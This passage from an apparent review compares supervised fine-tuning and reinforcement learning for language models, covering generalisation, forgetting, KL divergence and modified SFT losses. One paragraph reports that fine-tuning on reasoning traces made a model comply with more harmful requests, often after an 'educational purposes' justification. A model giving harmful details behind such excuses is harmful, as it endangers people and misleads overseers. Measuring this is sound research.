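Reinforcement learning raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. But with the new card values, the model trained with reinforcement learning still failed about 85 per cent of the time. Its gain also depended on having several attempts, with feedback from a checking program after each. With up to ten attempts, reinforcement learning added 6 points under the new card values, but with a single attempt it added only 0.5.

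Besides memorising examples, the SFT model may also have done worse because every training prompt stated the same rule, so it could lower its training loss without using that part of the prompt. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varying the instructions during SFT removed much of the problem. Adding worked reasoning to the responses helped with harder versions of the tasks, such as games with five cards. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the benchmarks in that study. The benefit of varied instructions fits the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, in which models stopped using a description that never affected the right answer.

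A theoretical analysis, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), suggests another way the data could matter. In its simplified model, both methods learn the training problems, but reinforcement learning spreads probability evenly over the correct answers. This helps when only one of those answers is correct for a new prompt. Demonstrations that always use the same answer don't train a model to keep assigning probability to the others.

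Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed some SFT first. When they applied it directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies and the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. After too much SFT, however, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules. Whether SFT is necessary depends on the base model and the task. Pyatkin and colleagues, for example, got high constraint-following scores without it.

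### Scores that fall before they rise

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that SFT on mathematics can improve coding and science too, but only after enough training. They tuned true base models on 20,480 mathematics problems. The larger model Qwen3-32B wrote the responses, each containing long reasoning with false starts and checks, followed by a correct solution. They trained for eight passes through the data, or 640 steps. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over three runs.

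| Training steps | AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | LiveCodeBench (coding, %) | GPQA-Diamond (science, %) | IFEval (constraints, %) | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

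After 20 steps of SFT, the model's mathematics score has risen somewhat, but its scores in coding, science and constraint following have fallen sharply. After one pass through the data, mathematics is much better than at the start, coding and science are slightly better, and constraint following is still worse. After eight passes, all four scores are higher than before training. Earlier researchers had taken results like those after one pass as evidence that SFT doesn't generalise.

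A low learning rate makes the early losses look worse. At a fifth of the usual rate, the IFEval score was still only 41.6 per cent after two passes. A developer who cautiously uses a low learning rate and few passes could therefore see the least generalisation.

Response length helps explain the dip. After 20 steps, the average science response had grown from 1,000 to 23,300 tokens, against a limit of 32,768, so many responses probably ran out of space before reaching an answer. The model had started writing long reasoning before it could use that reasoning effectively. On one geometry problem, the model after 40 steps repeatedly wrote that it was stuck until it reached the limit. After 640 steps, it solved the same problem by a second method, then found and corrected its earlier arithmetic mistake. Some of the dip therefore came from unfinished responses and need not mean that the model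 had forgotten anything.

### Data quality, ability and safety

More training on poor data did not help. Ren and colleagues replaced the responses with short human-written solutions of mixed quality for the same problems. The model ended with 20.4 per cent on coding and 52.8 on IFEval, both well below its starting scores.

They also trained Qwen3-14B on solved games of Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game in which SFT had done so badly. The solutions included long reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent and its coding score from 37.5 to 43.8. Imitating solutions to one narrow game can help with quite different problems, perhaps because the examples show how to search for an answer and check it.

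The benefit depended on the base model. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but weaker at mathematics, and training on Countdown raised its MATH500 score by less than a point. Even after training on the full mathematics data, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got slightly worse at coding (from 9.1 to 7.0 per cent) and still wrote about 29,000 tokens per problem. Stronger models may already have the skills that the examples draw out.

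Not every capable model recovered its ability to follow constraints either. Granite 4.1 8B's AIME score rose from 36.3 to 54.7 per cent, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 42.3. Training Qwen3-14B on only the final solutions, without the reasoning, gave a higher IFEval score (71.7) than training it on the full responses, but almost no gain on AIME.

Safety got worse as reasoning improved. Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0 per cent of 300 harmful requests before training, 23.3 per cent after training without the reasoning text, and 53.7 per cent after training with it, as judged by GPT-4.1. The two datasets had the same problems and final solutions, so the reasoning text was responsible for most of the increase.

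The trained model often began with a warning, wrote a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. A search for typical phrases found such justifications in 67.3 per cent of responses, up from 6.3 per cent before training. This evidence is only suggestive, because longer responses have more chances to match the phrases. The starting models had no safety tuning, so the results can't show how much safety a finished assistant would lose.

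Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own responses to the same prompt. With the same problems and number of training steps, SFT reached 66.0 per cent on AIME and GRPO reached at most 19.7 per cent. The SFT model learned from a larger model's solutions, while the GRPO model had only its own attempts, and the total compute differed. The result shows that good demonstrations can be very valuable, but not that imitation is generally better than reinforcement learning.

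### KL divergence and forgetting

A model can do well on a new task and still lose unrelated abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this by training an already tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then testing it on other benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at equal scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on the other benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially.

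Their explanation uses KL divergence, the measure with which Ghosh and colleagues compared tuned and base models. Here the starting model comes first in the formula:

KL = Σ p_start(y) · ln [p_start(y) / p_trained(y)], summed over possible outputs y

Suppose the correct answer to a question is one half, which a model can write as "1/2" or "0.5". The starting model writes "1/2" 80 per cent of the time and "0.5" 20 per cent. If training changes this to 90 and 10 per cent, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. If training changes it to 10 and 90 per cent, the divergence is about 1.36, roughly thirty times as large, although both trained models are always right. Reversing the order of the models in the formula, so that the trained model comes first, would give 1.15 in the second case.

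Suppose the starting model also makes mistakes, writing "1/2" 40 per cent of the time, "0.5" 10 per cent and a wrong answer 50 per cent. If reinforcement learning rewards both correct forms equally, it can remove the wrong answers and keep "1/2" four times as common as "0.5". Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, of all models that always answer correctly, the one that keeps the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions has the smallest KL divergence from it, with the two models swapped in the formula. SFT on a teacher's answers that are all "0.5" moves the model much further without making it more accurate.

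To test whether KL divergence predicts forgetting, researchers trained a small image network to recognise digits and clothing, then tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

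When SFT was trained on whichever correct digit labels were closest to the network's existing predictions, it forgot less than reinforcement learning and gave the best results of any method. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. The choice of target responses therefore matters more than whether training uses imitation or rewards.

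Reinforcement learning could have an advantage over SFT because it trains on the model's own outputs or because it usually penalises wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the science task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, updated throughout training, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Another method, which penalised wrong answers from a different model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The benefit therefore came from using the model's own outputs rather than from the penalties.

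Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, whose experiments included instruction following. They trained models on constraints from IFEval and questions from MMLU, using responses from Llama 3.3 70B for SFT. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned.

| Starting model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: average loss on other tasks |
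|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |

SFT improved IFEval scores more than reinforcement learning did, but it also reduced performance on other tasks more, especially for Llama. A lower learning rate made these losses smaller, but the model then learned less of the target task.

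A model trained with SFT on its own responses still forgot a lot if the researchers collected them all before training, perhaps because it soon moved away from the model that had written them. Collecting new responses at the start of each pass mostly solved the problem. Chen and colleagues also found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments, so it is a useful but imperfect guide. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why moving further from the starting model on a new task damages old abilities.

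### Changes to the SFT loss

Reinforcement learning is expensive because the model has to keep writing new responses. Researchers have therefore tried to get the same protection from fixed demonstrations by changing the SFT loss. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoFT*, describe many of these methods with one formula:

L = Σ [−aₜ · log p(yₜ) + λₜ · Dₜ], summed over response tokens

The weight aₜ controls how strongly the model learns each target token. Dₜ is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and λₜ is the weight on that penalty. Standard SFT sets every aₜ to 1 and every λₜ to 0.

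Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) sets the weight to the model's current probability for the token. The base model in the earlier example gave "Paris" a probability of 0.02, so DFT would reduce that token's effect on training to 2 per cent of normal. PriFT calculates its weights from a frozen copy of the starting model. ASFT combines DFT's weights with a KL penalty similar to the one in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation.

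Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should SFT Learn?* that low probability is an imperfect reason to ignore a token, because an unlikely token may be exactly what the demonstration should teach. Their method compares the token's probability with and without the user's prompt. If the prompt raises the probability from 1 to 10 per cent, the token probably matters to the task, even though it is still unlikely.

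SoFT sets a minimum probability for each target token. If the starting model gives the token a probability of 10 per cent and the minimum is 70, the token's training target becomes 70 per cent, and the other tokens share the remaining 30 in their original proportions. If the token is already above the minimum, SoFT uses the starting model's prediction as the training target.

Jing and colleagues compared seven training methods using the same data and training budget. The reasoning data had 36,000 responses from several teacher models, and the agent data covered tasks such as customer service and web search. The table shows combined scores (geometric means) on eight benchmarks, half of which differ from the training tasks.

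| Model and training data | Before training | Standard SFT | DFT | SoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, reasoning | 50.8 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 62.9 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, agent tasks | 30.1 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 36.9 |

SoFT had the best combined score each time, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about a tenth of standard SFT's. But it led SFT by less than a point on the smallest model. One SoFT hyperparameter was also tuned separately for each type of data, which may explain part of its advantage, and the comparison left out ASFT. DFT did worse than standard SFT in two of the three settings, so reducing the weight of unlikely tokens does not reliably help.

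### What carries over to broad instruction data

SFT on a single game with a fixed rule is very different from instruction tuning. T0 and Tk-Instruct were trained on many tasks by imitation alone and improved on held-out ones, so SFT can do more than memorise. The poor results of Chu and colleagues are better read as evidence of the risks of narrow data in which the instructions never change.

Forgetting may also be milder with broad data, because training continues to cover many abilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. If 10 per cent of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, the optimal model still produces it 10 per cent of the time, whereas training only on the new behaviour can eliminate it. But this protection extends only to abilities covered by the data, and training on mixed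 data still lowered some scores in the *SoFT* experiments.

The advantage of reinforcement learning is hardest to carry over to open-ended requests, because a program can check an equation but not whether a letter is tactful or a biography is true. Even for checkable constraints, rewards that raised IFBench scores made Tülu's general replies worse. Factual support in OLMo 3's biographies improved after DPO and RLVR, but those stages followed SFT and used different data, so this isn't a comparison from the same starting model.

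The best training length also depends on the kind of example. Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes through 2,500 long reasoning examples than from one pass through 20,000, using the same number of training steps. When Gekhman and colleagues used facts that the base model didn't know, accuracy peaked early and fell as the model memorised the rest of them. A broad instruction dataset can contain both kinds of example, so training long enough to teach the model to reason well may also make it forget facts.
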